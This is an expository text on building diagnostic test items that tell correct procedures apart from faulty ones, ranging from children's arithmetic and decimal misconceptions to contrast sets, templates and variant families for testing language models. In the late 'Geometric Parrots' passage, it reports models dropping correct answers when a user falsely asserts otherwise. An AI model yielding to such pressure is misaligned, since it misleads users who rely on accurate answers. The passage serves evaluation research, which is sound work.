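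A small edit to an item is often enough to tell two procedures apart. In (2*x* − 1)/3 − 1 = (*x* + 2)/3, the correct answer is 6. A student who doesn't multiply the separate 1 by 3 gets 4, and so does one who moves the other −1 across the equals sign without changing its sign. Replacing the separate 1 with a 2 makes the correct answer 9 and the faulty ones 5 and 7. When Xu and Yu varied the constants in equations of this form over small whole numbers, different procedures gave the same answer in 12 of the 54 combinations. Their proposed program looks for edits that change only one number and uses algebra software to check that the candidates' answers differ. They report no results from using it with students.

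A false correct occurs when a bug gives the same answer as the correct procedure. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) examined 343 cases in which students answered correctly but their reasoning revealed a misconception. Two items accounted for 71% of them: (−8) − (−5), and finding *A* in *A*/10 = 9/15. A student can get −3 for the first by calculating 8 − 5 and putting a minus sign in front, and 6 for the second by calculating 15 − 9.

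With those two items included, questions about procedures seemed much more prone to false corrects than conceptual questions, with an odds ratio of 5.6. After the researchers removed the two items, the ratio was 1.0. The question writers had chosen numbers that let faulty procedures give correct answers, and they could have found this by trying likely faulty procedures on the items beforehand. With (−5) − (−8), the first shortcut gives −3 instead of 3, and with *A*/10 = 12/15, the second gives 3 instead of 8.

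Some candidate procedures give the same answer on every item. Brown and colleagues describe one bug in which the student adds each column without carrying and then writes the total number of carries at the front. In another, the student puts each carry to the left of the next digit in the top number, so that a carried 1 turns a 9 into 19. These two bugs always produce the same answers, such as 2357 for 298 + 169. The evaluator should merge such candidates into one in the prediction table, and can separate them only with evidence beyond final answers, such as the written working.

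### Combined bugs

Students often have several bugs at once, and one can't always predict the result from the separate symptoms. VanLehn (1987), in *Student Modelling*, gives an example with smaller-from-larger and a rule that zero minus anything is zero:

| Bugs present | 50 − 28 | 712 − 56 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 656 |
| Zero minus anything is zero | 30 | 706 |
| Smaller-from-larger | 38 | 744 |
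| Both | 30 | 744 |

(VanLehn's table has 756 where this one has 706, but the rule he describes gives 706.) A student with both bugs shows only the zero rule on the first item and only smaller-from-larger on the second. In the second item, the zero rule alone causes an error because borrowing turns the 1 in the tens column into a zero. A student who also has smaller-from-larger never borrows, so that zero never appears.

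If an evaluator's table contained only single bugs, neither bug would fit both answers, and the evaluator might conclude that the student switches between the two bugs. Scott (1995), in *MADLab*, uses the term *bug masking* for cases where a bug's presence in a combination has no simple relationship to how well that combination explains the answers. In tests with student errors in the programming language Prolog, Scott found that the choice of questions affected the amount of masking, but his measure could not show by how much.

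For this reason, the prediction table should include plausible combinations as candidates in their own right. Adding them to the four-procedure example gives:

| Bugs present | 305 − 197 | 47 − 27 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 20 |
| Smaller-from-larger | 292 | 20 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | 18 | 20 |
| N − N = N | 198 | 27 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero and N − N = N | 118 | 27 |
| Smaller-from-larger and N − N = N | 292 | 27 |

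The two items separate all six rows. Adding Borrow-Across-Zero to either row with smaller-from-larger doesn't change the answers to these or any other items, because a student with smaller-from-larger never borrows. If a teacher corrected that error, Borrow-Across-Zero might then appear in the student's answers for the first time.

Some combinations are less awkward because the effects of the faults add up. In Xu and Yu's equation with the correct answer 9, one fault lowers the answer by 4 and the other by 2, so a student with both faults gets 3.

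The number of combinations soon becomes a problem. The diagnostic program Buggy, which had the same name as the game, had a library of 55 bugs and treated every pair as a further candidate, about 3,025 in all. It grouped them in advance by the answer each would give to the first problem on a test, then to the second, and so on. An ideal test would leave each candidate in its own group, but VanLehn reports that short tests that do this are very hard to find. Burton had found students with four bugs at once, and covering every combination of four would have required about nine million candidates. A practical compromise is to include only combinations of bugs that are common or already suspected, and to add others when the answers suggest them.

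### Open answers and multiple choice

A prediction table works best with open answers, because a student can then give exactly the answer their procedure produces. Suppose a multiple-choice version of 305 − 117 offers 188, 212, 198 and 178. A student with Borrow-Across-Zero works out 98, doesn't find it among the options, and has to choose in some other way that the table doesn't predict.

In *Open-Ended Versus Multiple-Choice Response Formats*, Birenbaum and Tatsuoka compared the two formats using a 38-item test of adding fractions. Of 285 eighth-grade students, 148 wrote their own answers and 137 chose from options. Each multiple-choice item had five wrong options, taken from common errors in a pilot study. Scores alone showed little difference between the two groups.

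The wrong answers were much easier to interpret in the open version, where Birenbaum and Tatsuoka could match 84.5% of students' response patterns to a bug that made sense, significantly more than in the multiple-choice version. Students who chose from options also made a wider variety of errors, as if they applied their rules less consistently. Birenbaum and Tatsuoka suggest that the options gave them cues, so some judged which answer looked right instead of doing the whole calculation. The researchers did not assign students to formats at random, and the groups came from two consecutive school years, but their similar scores make a difference in ability an unlikely explanation.

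If an evaluator has to use multiple choice, the options should include every answer in that row of the prediction table, along with "none of these". This keeps the candidate procedures separate in principle, but students or models can still work backwards from the options. Converting an existing multiple-choice question into an open one is usually better.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the answers so far, while a fixed test gives everyone the same items. With the original four candidates and no slips, an evaluator who starts with 305 − 117 can stop if the answer is 212 or 98, and needs 47 − 27 only if the answer is 188. If the candidates are equally likely, the adaptive test takes an average of 1.5 items instead of the two in the fixed test.

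The savings are greater with a long list of candidates. Burton's IDebuggy, an interactive version of DEBUGGY, kept a set of diagnoses consistent with the student's answers and tried to construct a subtraction problem for which each diagnosis predicted a different answer. Such a problem doesn't always exist, so after a fixed amount of searching the program used the best one it had found. VanLehn reports that this approach can reach an accurate diagnosis with far fewer items than a fixed test needs, although students sometimes had to wait too long for the next problem. The wait matters much less with modern computers, and it doesn't affect a language model's answers.

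Adaptive tests are more vulnerable than fixed tests to an early slip. If a student who knows how to subtract slips and answers 305 − 117 with 98, a program that assumes every answer reflects the student's procedure will stop and report Borrow-Across-Zero. The program can reduce this risk by continuing to consider unlikely candidates and checking the leading diagnosis with another item. Fixed tests also make it easier to compare several models, or the same model before and after retraining, because the items don't change. A reasonable plan is to give every student or model a short fixed set and add follow-up items only where the results are ambiguous.

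### Control items

The first step in selecting items was to discard those on which all the candidates agree, such as 58 − 23. A few that every candidate gets right are worth putting back as *control items*. They can't distinguish between the candidates, but a wrong answer to one suggests a problem that the table doesn't cover. The student may have copied the numbers incorrectly or misunderstood the minus sign, or the evaluator may have misread the answer.

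Controls are most useful when they resemble the separating items. If someone gets 58 − 23 right and 305 − 117 wrong, they may have trouble with three-digit numbers in general. A correct answer to 315 − 117 makes that less likely. This item is a control for Borrow-Across-Zero but not for every procedure in the table, because smaller-from-larger gets it wrong.

BUGGY checked its players' diagnoses in a similar way. When a player announced a diagnosis, the game generated five problems and tried to include three that triggered the bug and two that the simulated student would get right. A player who had noticed only that the student was often wrong, without knowing when, would probably fail. Brown and colleagues had also written a more elaborate routine that found all the bugs consistent with the evidence and chose problems to tell them apart. They dropped it because it took too long to run and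 the simpler one worked surprisingly well.

### Mutation testing

Programmers use a closely related method, *mutation testing*, to judge how good a set of software tests is. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, and plants one small fault in each, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". It then runs the tests on every mutant. The tests detect a mutant if its output differs from the original program's on at least one test. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests detect, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original on every input.

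Such mutants are called *equivalent*, and no set of tests can detect them. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent, so when a mutant survives, the tester may not know whether the tests are too weak or the mutant is equivalent. The same doubt arises when two columns of a prediction table are identical. The pool may lack an item that separates the two candidates, or the candidates may always give the same answers, as the two carrying bugs do.

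An evaluator can score a diagnostic test this way by treating the faulty candidates as mutants of the correct procedure. In the four-procedure example, 305 − 117 alone detects smaller-from-larger and Borrow-Across-Zero but not N − N = N, so it scores two out of three. Adding 47 − 27 raises the score to three out of three.

A perfect score means that every listed bug would cause at least one wrong answer, but those answers may not show which bug is responsible, as in the example with only right and wrong marks. To detect all of 55 bugs, a test has to distinguish each bug's column from the correct one, but to diagnose them it has to distinguish all 1,540 pairs among the 56 columns. A small test made only to detect bugs may therefore be poor at identifying them.

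Mutation testers usually plant one fault at a time because they assume that tests that catch single faults will also catch most combinations. That may be enough for detecting faults, but it isn't enough for diagnosing them, because two bugs can mask each other, as in VanLehn's example.

### Teaching dimension

Learning theory studies a version of this problem in which a teacher wants to convey a rule with as few examples as possible to a learner who knows only that the rule belongs to some class. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) defines a *teaching set* for a rule as a set of correctly labeled examples that no other rule in the class fits. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most examples.

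The usual definition of teaching dimension has only two labels, but the idea also applies to items with many possible answers. With the four items in the first prediction table, each bug can be identified from one example. To identify the correct procedure, a teacher needs two examples: 305 − 117 = 188, which excludes two of the bugs, and 47 − 27 = 20, which excludes the third. The teaching dimension is therefore 2. Adding 305 − 197 to the items reduces it to 1. The keystones in the work on potemkin understanding are minimal teaching sets for the correct interpretation.

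A tester has a harder job than a teacher because the tester doesn't know the rule in advance. After a successful test, whether fixed or adaptive, only one candidate fits all the answers, so the items and answers form a teaching set for that candidate. If there are no slips, the teaching dimension is therefore a lower bound on the number of items needed in the worst case.

Showing that a model has no faults is harder than finding one, as a class discussed in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) illustrates. The class consists of the empty set and all sets with a single element. In terms of bugs, there are *n* items and *n* bugs, and each bug causes an error on a different item. One wrong answer identifies the bug, but showing that there is no bug requires testing all *n* items, because any item left out might be the one that triggers a fault. Real bugs usually affect many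 items, which makes the task easier, but a list of rare and unrelated faults comes close to this case.

The same paper describes an infinite class, simple by one standard measure of complexity, in which no rule has a finite teaching set. With such a class, the tester may have to limit the candidates to get an answer at all. Greedy methods are also hard to analyze in this theory. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) studies a greedy method that narrows a class step by step until a single rule is left. Before that work, it was unclear how large the resulting teaching sets could be for general classes, even for the simplest version of the method.

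### Procedures outside the table

All these methods can distinguish only between candidates in the table. VanLehn warns that when a student has a bug that isn't in the library, a diagnostic program will try to fit a combination of other bugs to the student's answers and may get the diagnosis completely wrong.

The small subtraction table can go wrong in this way. One of the repairs in the previous section's derivation leads a student to skip the reduction but still add ten to the zero. This bug, which isn't in the table, gives 118 for 305 − 197. The only row with 118 is the combination of Borrow-Across-Zero and N − N = N, so an evaluator using that item alone would report two bugs that the student doesn't have. The second item prevents this mistake because the student correctly answers 47 − 27 with 20, while the combination gives 27. No row contains both 118 and 20, so the evaluator should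 record an unknown procedure.

A test longer than the minimum can therefore be better, because once the listed candidates have been separated, every further item is another chance for an unlisted procedure to give an answer that none of them predicts. Learning theorists have a related measure, the *extended teaching dimension*, which also covers unlisted rules. It is roughly the number of items needed, in the worst case, to leave at most one listed rule that fits the answers, whatever rule produced them. According to *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016), Hegedüs showed that this measure is closely related to the number of questions a learner needs to ask to identify a listed rule.

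Even then, an unlisted procedure may agree with a listed one on every item. Adding varied items makes this less likely, especially if they include kinds that all the listed procedures handle easily.

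## Diagnostic tests built for schools and what they found

Education researchers have built complete tests on these principles and given them to large numbers of students. Their tests on negative numbers, balance scales and decimals show how carefully chosen items work in practice, when some students use procedures that nobody has listed.

### Signed numbers

In *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980) gave 127 eighth graders 64 additions and subtractions with positive and negative numbers. The students had just had three weeks of lessons on the topic and wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options. The test had four items of each of sixteen types, such as a negative number plus a larger positive one.

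BUGGY ran a faulty procedure to see what answers it gave, whereas Tatsuoka and colleagues worked back from each answer to the choices that could have led to it. When adding two numbers, a student has to decide the size and sign of the answer. The student might find the size by doing the right operation, by always adding the two sizes, or by always subtracting the smaller size from the larger. The researchers listed six possible rules for the sign, which makes 3 × 6 = 18 candidate procedures.

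An *error vector* is a row of ones and zeros that records which of these choices fit an answer. Suppose a student says that −5 + 6 = +11. Only adding the sizes gives 11, so the vector for size is (0, 1, 0). Three of the sign rules would give a plus. The student then says that +7 + −9 = +16, which again requires adding the sizes, and three sign rules would give a plus here too:

| Sign rule | Fits −5 + 6 = +11 | Fits +7 + −9 = +16 |
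|---|---|---|
| Sign of the larger number | 1 | 0 |
| Sign of the smaller number | 0 | 1 |
| Always plus | 1 | 1 |
| Always minus | 0 | 0 |
| Sign of the first number | 0 | 1 |
| Sign of the second number | 1 | 0 |

"Larger" and "smaller" refer to size, ignoring the sign. Multiplying the two columns row by row leaves a single 1, at "always plus". The student therefore seems to add the sizes and write a plus every time. This rule predicts +7 for −3 + −4, which matches the student's answer in the example.

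The method amounts to a table of predictions that treats size and sign separately. Tatsuoka and colleagues state that four items are always enough to identify a student's rule, if the student uses it consistently. For example, each of the six sign rules gives a different sequence of signs on −6 + 4, −3 + 12 and 3 + −5, and these items also reveal anyone who always adds the sizes. A fourth item, −5 + −7, separates students who always subtract the sizes from those who know when to add them.

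The two students below show how little we can learn from a total score. Their teachers had taught them to subtract by changing the minus to a plus and reversing the sign of the second number, so 2 − 11 becomes 2 + −11.

| Item | Correct answer | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 + 4 | −2 | −2 | −10 |
| −14 + −5 | −19 | −19 | −19 |
| 2 − 11 | −9 | 13 | −13 |
| 9 − (−7) | 16 | 2 | 16 |

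The first student adds correctly but forgets to reverse the sign of the second number when subtracting. The second student reverses it correctly, but then always adds the sizes and takes the sign of the larger number. Of the sixteen item types, the first student gets seven right and the second gets eight. Their marks are almost the same, but the first needs help with subtraction and the second with addition.

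All the second student's correct answers come from a wrong rule that happens to work when the two numbers to be added have the same sign. Tatsuoka and colleagues suggested calling such answers false corrects. When they stopped giving credit for them, they re-marked as many as 27 of the 64 items (42%) as wrong in some cases. Birenbaum (1981), in *Error Analysis*, also compared ordinary scores with scores based on whether the student's apparent method was correct, and concluded that ordinary scores give little information by comparison.

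Subtraction is harder to diagnose because two faults can cancel out. When converting 7 − 8 to addition, a student might reverse the wrong sign and get −7 + 8. If the student also always gives the answer the sign of the first number, the result is −1, which is correct. Combining the conversion faults with the addition faults gives nearly 300 possible wrong rules. At the time, Tatsuoka and colleagues had built an adaptive test only for addition.

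They also found that students who had learned with a number line made quite different errors from students who had learned verbal rules, so they doubted that a single network like the one behind BUGGY could cover every student's errors in signed numbers. They had designed their own error vectors around the verbal rules and were unsure how well these would work for the number-line group. An evaluator who borrows a test should check whether its list of faults suits learners who were trained differently.

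### The balance scale

In a task devised by Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget, a child sees a beam with pegs at equal distances on either side of its centre. Weights sit on one peg on each side, and a support holds the beam still. The child has to say which side would go down if the beam were released, or whether it would balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre and compare the products.

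The psychologist Robert Siegler turned this into a diagnostic test, which McClelland and Jenkins (1991) describe in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*. It had 24 problems, four of each of six types. In three of the types, called conflict problems, one side has more weights but the other side has them further out. Siegler named these types after the correct answer. The side with more weights goes down in *conflict-weight* problems, the side with the greater distance goes down in *conflict-distance* problems, and the beam stays level in *conflict-balance* problems.

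Siegler proposed four rules. A child using Rule I looks only at the number of weights. A child using Rule II also looks at distance, but only if the weights are equal. A child using Rule III always considers both but has to guess when they conflict. Rule IV is the correct method. Later researchers added a rule in which the child adds weight and distance on each side instead of multiplying them.

Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, list the percentage of correct answers one would expect from each rule. On a test like Siegler's, with four problems of each type, their percentages give these expected numbers of correct answers:

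| Problem type | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition rule | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Weights differ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distances differ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Conflict-weight | 4 | 4 | 1⅓ | 0 | 4 |
| Conflict-distance | 0 | 0 | 1⅓ | 0 | 4 |
| Conflict-balance | 0 | 0 | 1⅓ | 0 | 4 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 24 |

If a beam has three weights on the third peg to the left and two weights on the fourth peg to the right, the products of weight and distance are 9 and 8, so the left side goes down. Children using Rule I or II get this right because there are more weights on the left. A child who has realised that distance always matters has to guess, and one who adds weight and distance gets 6 on each side and says the beam will balance. Children can therefore get worse at conflict-weight problems as their understanding improves.

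This progress does not show in the total scores. Rules II and III both have an expected score of 16, and a child who adds weight and distance scores no better than one who ignores distance. The pattern of scores across the six problem types distinguishes all five rules.

If scores on an item correlate negatively with scores on the others, the item may be easier for people with a cruder procedure, which would make it especially useful in a diagnostic test. Test developers often drop such items. *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) reports that one study of 314 children left conflict-weight problems out of part of its analysis because scores on them correlated negatively with scores on the other problem types.

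The zeros in the addition column depend on the numbers chosen. In a conflict problem with five weights on the second peg on the left and two on the fourth peg on the right, the products are 10 and 8 and the sums are 7 and 6. Adding and multiplying both give the correct answer, so the answer doesn't show which one a child used. *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding* (2020) sorted children into five groups by their answers to a balance test. The group that added scored highest, with 69.9% correct. Two other groups scored 60.5% and 61.9%, but only the 61.9% group followed a strategy that the researchers had proposed.

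Siegler counted a child as using a rule if fewer than four of the child's 24 answers departed from it. Of the children old enough to answer consistently, about 90% fitted one of the four rules. Hofman and colleagues object that a procedure like this does not properly allow for error and can overlook rules that nobody thought of in advance. Rule III makes the second problem worse because it involves guessing, which is compatible with many patterns of answers.

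Researchers also disagree about whether children use distinct rules. McClelland and Jenkins describe a small neural network that learned from balance problems without being programmed with a rule, and report that its answers captured the essence of Siegler's findings. Schapiro and McClelland point out that children do better when the products on the two sides are further apart. This difference shouldn't affect a child who only checks which side has more weights. Researchers can test for the effect by varying the difference between the products within each item type.

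The test setting may matter too. Hofman and colleagues found clearer evidence of distinct rules in 779 children who took a paper test than in 808 who played an online version with a time limit, feedback and rewards. The online group was younger on average, so the setting may not be the only reason.

### Difficulty and diagnostic value

Difficult items are not necessarily diagnostic. Dutch researchers examined this in 2020 with 54 subtraction items and 264 third graders, counting how often each item led to one of three related errors. For 43 − 17, a student who takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 34, one who does this and also reduces the tens gets 24, and one who borrows without reducing the tens gets 36.

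The researchers found no significant correlation between an item's difficulty and how often it led to these errors. The number of digits in the number being subtracted mattered more. When the starting number had three or four digits, subtracting a three-digit number, as in 634 − 251 or 1000 − 340, produced the errors more often than subtracting a two-digit number.

Items like 1000 − 20 were the least useful. When students got them wrong, they often wrote 800 or 80, which are different mistakes. The researchers suspect that students counted back from 1000 instead of splitting the numbers into hundreds, tens and units, and so never reached the step where the fault occurs. These items also went to a weaker group of students, which may have affected the errors too.

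Students may switch to another method when the numbers make it easy, so the researchers chose digits to prevent this. They avoided units digits of 8 and 9 because a student can solve 76 − 48 by subtracting 50 and adding 2. They also kept the two numbers more than 10 apart, since students tend to solve something like 73 − 67 by counting up. Finally, they ruled out items like 82 − 27, because a student who reduces the tens digit by 1 but then takes 2 from 7 still gets the correct answer, 55.

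Students made the three errors more often on multiple-choice items than on open ones, partly because almost all the wrong options were the errors the researchers were looking for. The errors were about as common on word problems as on bare sums.

### The Decimal Comparison Test

The wording of a question can hide a fault. *Travelling the Road to Expertise* (Stacey, 2005) describes a British government survey that asked 15-year-olds to find the largest of 0.625, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, and 61% answered correctly. When the question asked for the smallest number in the same set, only 37% did.

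Some students read the digits after the point as a whole number. They correctly choose 0.625 as the largest, because 625 is more than 375, but wrongly choose 0.5 as the smallest, as 22% of the students did. Another 34% chose 0.625 as the smallest, an error the survey team hadn't known students made. This error fits a belief that 0.625 is something like 1/625. Only 5% chose 0.25 or 0.375, so very few of the wrong answers look like random guesses.

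The second question also produces false corrects. Some students think that any number of thousandths is less than any number of hundredths. This belief should lead them to wrongly pick 0.5 as the largest, but correctly pick 0.125 as the smallest.

Kaye Stacey and Vicki Steinle, at the University of Melbourne, developed a test that separates these groups. Students circle the larger number in each of 30 pairs of decimals, which takes about ten minutes. In a study that began in 1995, students from 12 Melbourne schools took the test 9,862 times. There were 3,204 students, in Grades 4 to 10, and some took it as many as seven times.

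Stacey gives one example of each of five item types, with the answers to expect from students who think in different ways. The larger number comes first here, though not in the test:

| Pair | Whole number | Whole number, but zero makes it small | Thousandths below hundredths | Reversed, like 1/3 and 1/4 | Unsure after two places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 and 4.63 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
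| 5.736 and 5.62 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 4.7 and 4.08 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 4.4502 and 4.45 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

The first two columns describe students who generally think longer decimals are larger, and the next two describe students who think shorter decimals are larger. Students in the last column get most pairs right but fail when the first two decimal places match. Stacey calls students who get every type right *apparent experts*.

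This classification uses 24 of the 30 pairs. A student who reads the digits as a whole number should get 15 of the 24 right, and so should one who puts all thousandths below all hundredths, though the two make opposite mistakes. A student passes a type of item with at most one error and fails it with at most one correct answer, so a single slip doesn't change the diagnosis.

Even a score near zero can be informative. Steinle and Stacey's *Further Evidence of Conceptual Difficulties with Decimal Notation* (2002) reports that students got at least 25 of the 30 pairs wrong in about 1% of the tests. To do this consistently, a student has to order the decimals correctly and then choose the wrong one. Some may have misread the instructions. On the 51 occasions when such a student took the test again, 43% of the results were expert and 24% were almost entirely wrong again. Steinle and Stacey suspect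 many of these students believe that decimals starting with 0 are less than zero.

Two of the most revealing item types look almost too easy to include. More than 10% of the Grade 8 students consistently chose 0.3 as larger than 0.4. Earlier studies had left out pairs like this, presumably because they look so easy. From Grade 6 onwards, about 10% of students did well on the basic items but failed on unusual pairs like 4.4502 and 4.45, where the longer number is the shorter one with extra digits.

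Stacey attributes the second result partly to teaching that relies on money and on rounding to two places. A student who thinks of both numbers as $4.45 cannot choose between them. Teachers described students in this group as having "just a few more little things to learn", but Stacey warns that some have almost no understanding of place value.

Faults like these can last for years. Around 40% of students who judged decimals by their length were in the same broad group on their next test, about eight months later. Stacey suggests that many misconceptions persist because students get a reasonable number of questions right and blame their wrong answers on carelessness.

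The researchers settled on these item types after results from 1,853 students on an earlier, 25-item version of the test showed that some items they had considered equivalent were not. Steinle and Stacey (2003), in *Exploring the right, probing questions to uncover decimal misconceptions*, then checked the new version. They define an item type as a set of comparisons that any student who thinks consistently should get all right or all wrong. In the 2,331 tests with at least one error, the most common score on every type was full marks and the next most common was zero.

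One item, the pair 0.5 and 0.75, didn't fit its type. Students who put thousandths below hundredths were expected to choose 0.5 as the larger number, but 24% of them got the pair right, compared with 2% to 4% on the other items of that type. Steinle and Stacey think some recognised the numbers as a half and three quarters. They concluded that the pair should not be in that group, because a student can answer it without using the procedure it is meant to test.

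Such a result can show that the theory needs changing as well as the item. Steinle and Stacey found that students who treated longer decimals as larger did somewhat better when comparing 4.8 with 4.63 than when comparing similar pairs starting with 0. They took this as a sign that some students use different strategies for numbers above and below 1. This distinction was not in the existing categories, and it could guide the choice of new items.

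### Apparent experts

By Grade 10, about 70% of students were apparent experts. Stacey thinks this overstates how many understand decimals, because two simple rules answer every question on the test correctly. One is to compare the digits from left to right until they differ. The other is to add zeros until both decimals are the same length and then compare them as whole numbers, so that 4.8 and 4.63 become 480 and 463. Both rules are correct, and a student can follow either without knowing what the digits mean.

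Such a student has no bug in comparing decimals, but treating the result as evidence about other tasks can mislead. Stacey reports that apparent experts often fail on other tasks. For example, they may be unable to place decimals on a number line, or may not realise that 0.12345 is much closer to 0.12 than to 0.13.

Other apparent experts have a faulty rule that the test fails to catch. For example, a student might be able to compare only two decimal places and guess when they match. The test has four items like 4.4502 and 4.45, and students need at least three correct answers to pass. Random guessing succeeds with probability 5/16 (31%), so nearly a third of such students would count as experts if they got everything else right. A student who always chooses the longer number when the first two places match would pass every time.

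Steinle and Stacey (2003) found evidence of a related rule, in which students compare decimals of up to two places correctly but choose the longer number as the larger when there are more places. The pair 0.04 and 0.038 exposes this rule because the longer number is smaller. The pair was in the test but wasn't used to classify students. Among the apparent experts who had made at least one error on the test, only 79% got this pair right, though they scored above 90% on every item used in the classification.

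Retesting revealed some of these students. About 10% of apparent experts were no longer in that group on their next test, and a disproportionate number had moved to the groups that fail on unusual pairs. Stacey suggests they had only partly remembered one of the two rules and filled the gap differently each time. Later versions of the test for older students include more items with zeros and allow students to say that two decimals, such as 0.8 and 0.80, are equal.

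## Writing diagnostic items for language models

Subtraction and decimal comparison have short correct methods that an evaluator can write as programs, but most tasks people give language models do not. For example, nobody can write a short program that reads a news report and works out which of two events happened first. A suspected shortcut, such as "the event mentioned first happened first", is often much easier to write down. An evaluator who can state the shortcut can look for items where it gives a different answer than a careful human reader would. Evaluators usually make such an item by slightly changing an existing one.

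### Edits that change the answer

To make a *contrast set*, an evaluator edits a test item in small ways that usually change the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed the method and applied it to ten existing datasets. One of their items says that Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", and the model has to decide which event came first. The edit replaces "once" with "before". Here are the correct answers, with those of two possible shortcuts:

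| Connecting word | Correct | Order of mention | Being picked comes before a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | Picked first | Progression first | Picked first |
| before | Progression first | Progression first | Picked first |

Each shortcut gets one item right and one wrong. So does any other procedure that ignores the connecting word when picking one of the two orders, because it gives the same answer to both items and the correct answers differ. The pair can therefore expose faults of this kind that nobody has listed. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues count a model as consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every item in the set right.

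Ordinary test items often fail to expose flawed procedures because they share regularities that nobody intended. In one reading test that Gardner and colleagues edited, questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the paragraph, and 2 was the most common answer to "How many" questions. A small edit keeps most such regularities in place while changing the answer, so a model that relies on them answers incorrectly. Roughly 1,000 edited items took about a week of one person's work. Models from 2020 scored lower on the edited items than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

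Gardner and colleagues advise the people who wrote a test to edit its items themselves, without looking at a model's answers while they do it, so that the edits aren't tailored to one model's quirks. They also note that the resulting contrast set can reveal faults in a model but can't prove it has none, because no set contains every possible edit.

People fail on such edits too. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether someone can work out how a scene changes after something in it moves. People were right on 84% of questions whose answer stayed the same after the motion, but on only 68.5% of those whose answer changed. On changed questions about which things are nearer, they scored 54%, and every error was the answer from before the motion. This suggests that they had not updated their picture of the scene. The evidence would be weaker if these questions had only two possible answers, because any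 wrong answer would then have to be the old one. An evaluator who wants to interpret the errors should choose edits that allow other wrong answers.

### Edits that should not change the answer

Some shortcuts rely on features that shouldn't affect the answer. Changing Colonel Collins to Captain Reyes in an item leaves the order of events the same, so a model that changes its answer is either using the name or answering unreliably. A model that always answers "picked first" also passes this test, so these edits are useful only alongside edits that change the correct answer.

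Adding an unsupported remark from the user is another change that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) built a visual reasoning test in which a program draws each image and computes the answers. After a model had answered, they showed it the same image and question again, with a user confidently asserting something false. They also ran a control without the assertion, since models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. The assertion made ten models abandon correct answers more often than in the control, by 6 to 73 percentage points depending on the model.

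Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned correct answers least often, but it was also the least likely to correct wrong ones. Some of its stability may therefore come from a tendency to keep any answer, right or wrong. xAI's Grok 4.6 kept correct answers about as often and corrected considerably more wrong ones.

### Templates

A *template* is a question with blanks for names and numbers, which a program can fill in to generate any number of versions. For example, a template might ask how many boxes a baker needs if she packs her rolls in boxes of six. A model that divides and drops the remainder gives the correct answer, 8, for 48 rolls, but it also gives 8 for 50 rolls, when she needs 9 boxes.

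If the program draws the number of rolls at random, the flawed shortcut still gives the correct answer about one time in six. But someone who wants tidy arithmetic may allow only multiples of six, and then no version of the template will expose the flaw.

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which first appeared in 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a public dataset, into templates and generated 50 new versions of each. The 25 models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, tended to score lower on the new versions. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were not really reasoning.

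Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. With just 100 original questions, the test could have missed small drops in the others. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder whatever method a model uses. After adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

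Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight models with four other prompt formats, two in ordinary language and two that asked for Python code, so that a computer would do the arithmetic. For five models, the drop was no longer significant in any of the four. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it remained in both ordinary-language formats but not in the code formats, which would fit a weakness in arithmetic. The same kind of drop can therefore have different causes in different models. A fall in accuracy shows that a model is fragile, meaning that a change that shouldn't matter much affects its performance, but it doesn't show which procedure the model is using.

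By 2026, strong models did well enough on school word problems to help find faults in the templates. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the 100 templates in 15 languages. The researchers generated 20 versions of each problem and gave them to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They then reviewed every template it got wrong, reading its reasoning to see whether the model or the question was at fault.

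### Humanity's First Exam

A newer test applies the same idea to tasks that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from leading companies 544 short questions, some with images. For one question, models see a table of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

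The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer correctly on every try and every variant in a family, those five averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These figures measure reliability, and random slips alone could produce a fall of this kind. A model that makes random errors on 3% of its answers gets four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. To tell a bug from slips, an evaluator would need to sample repeatedly and check whether the errors fall on the same variants each time.

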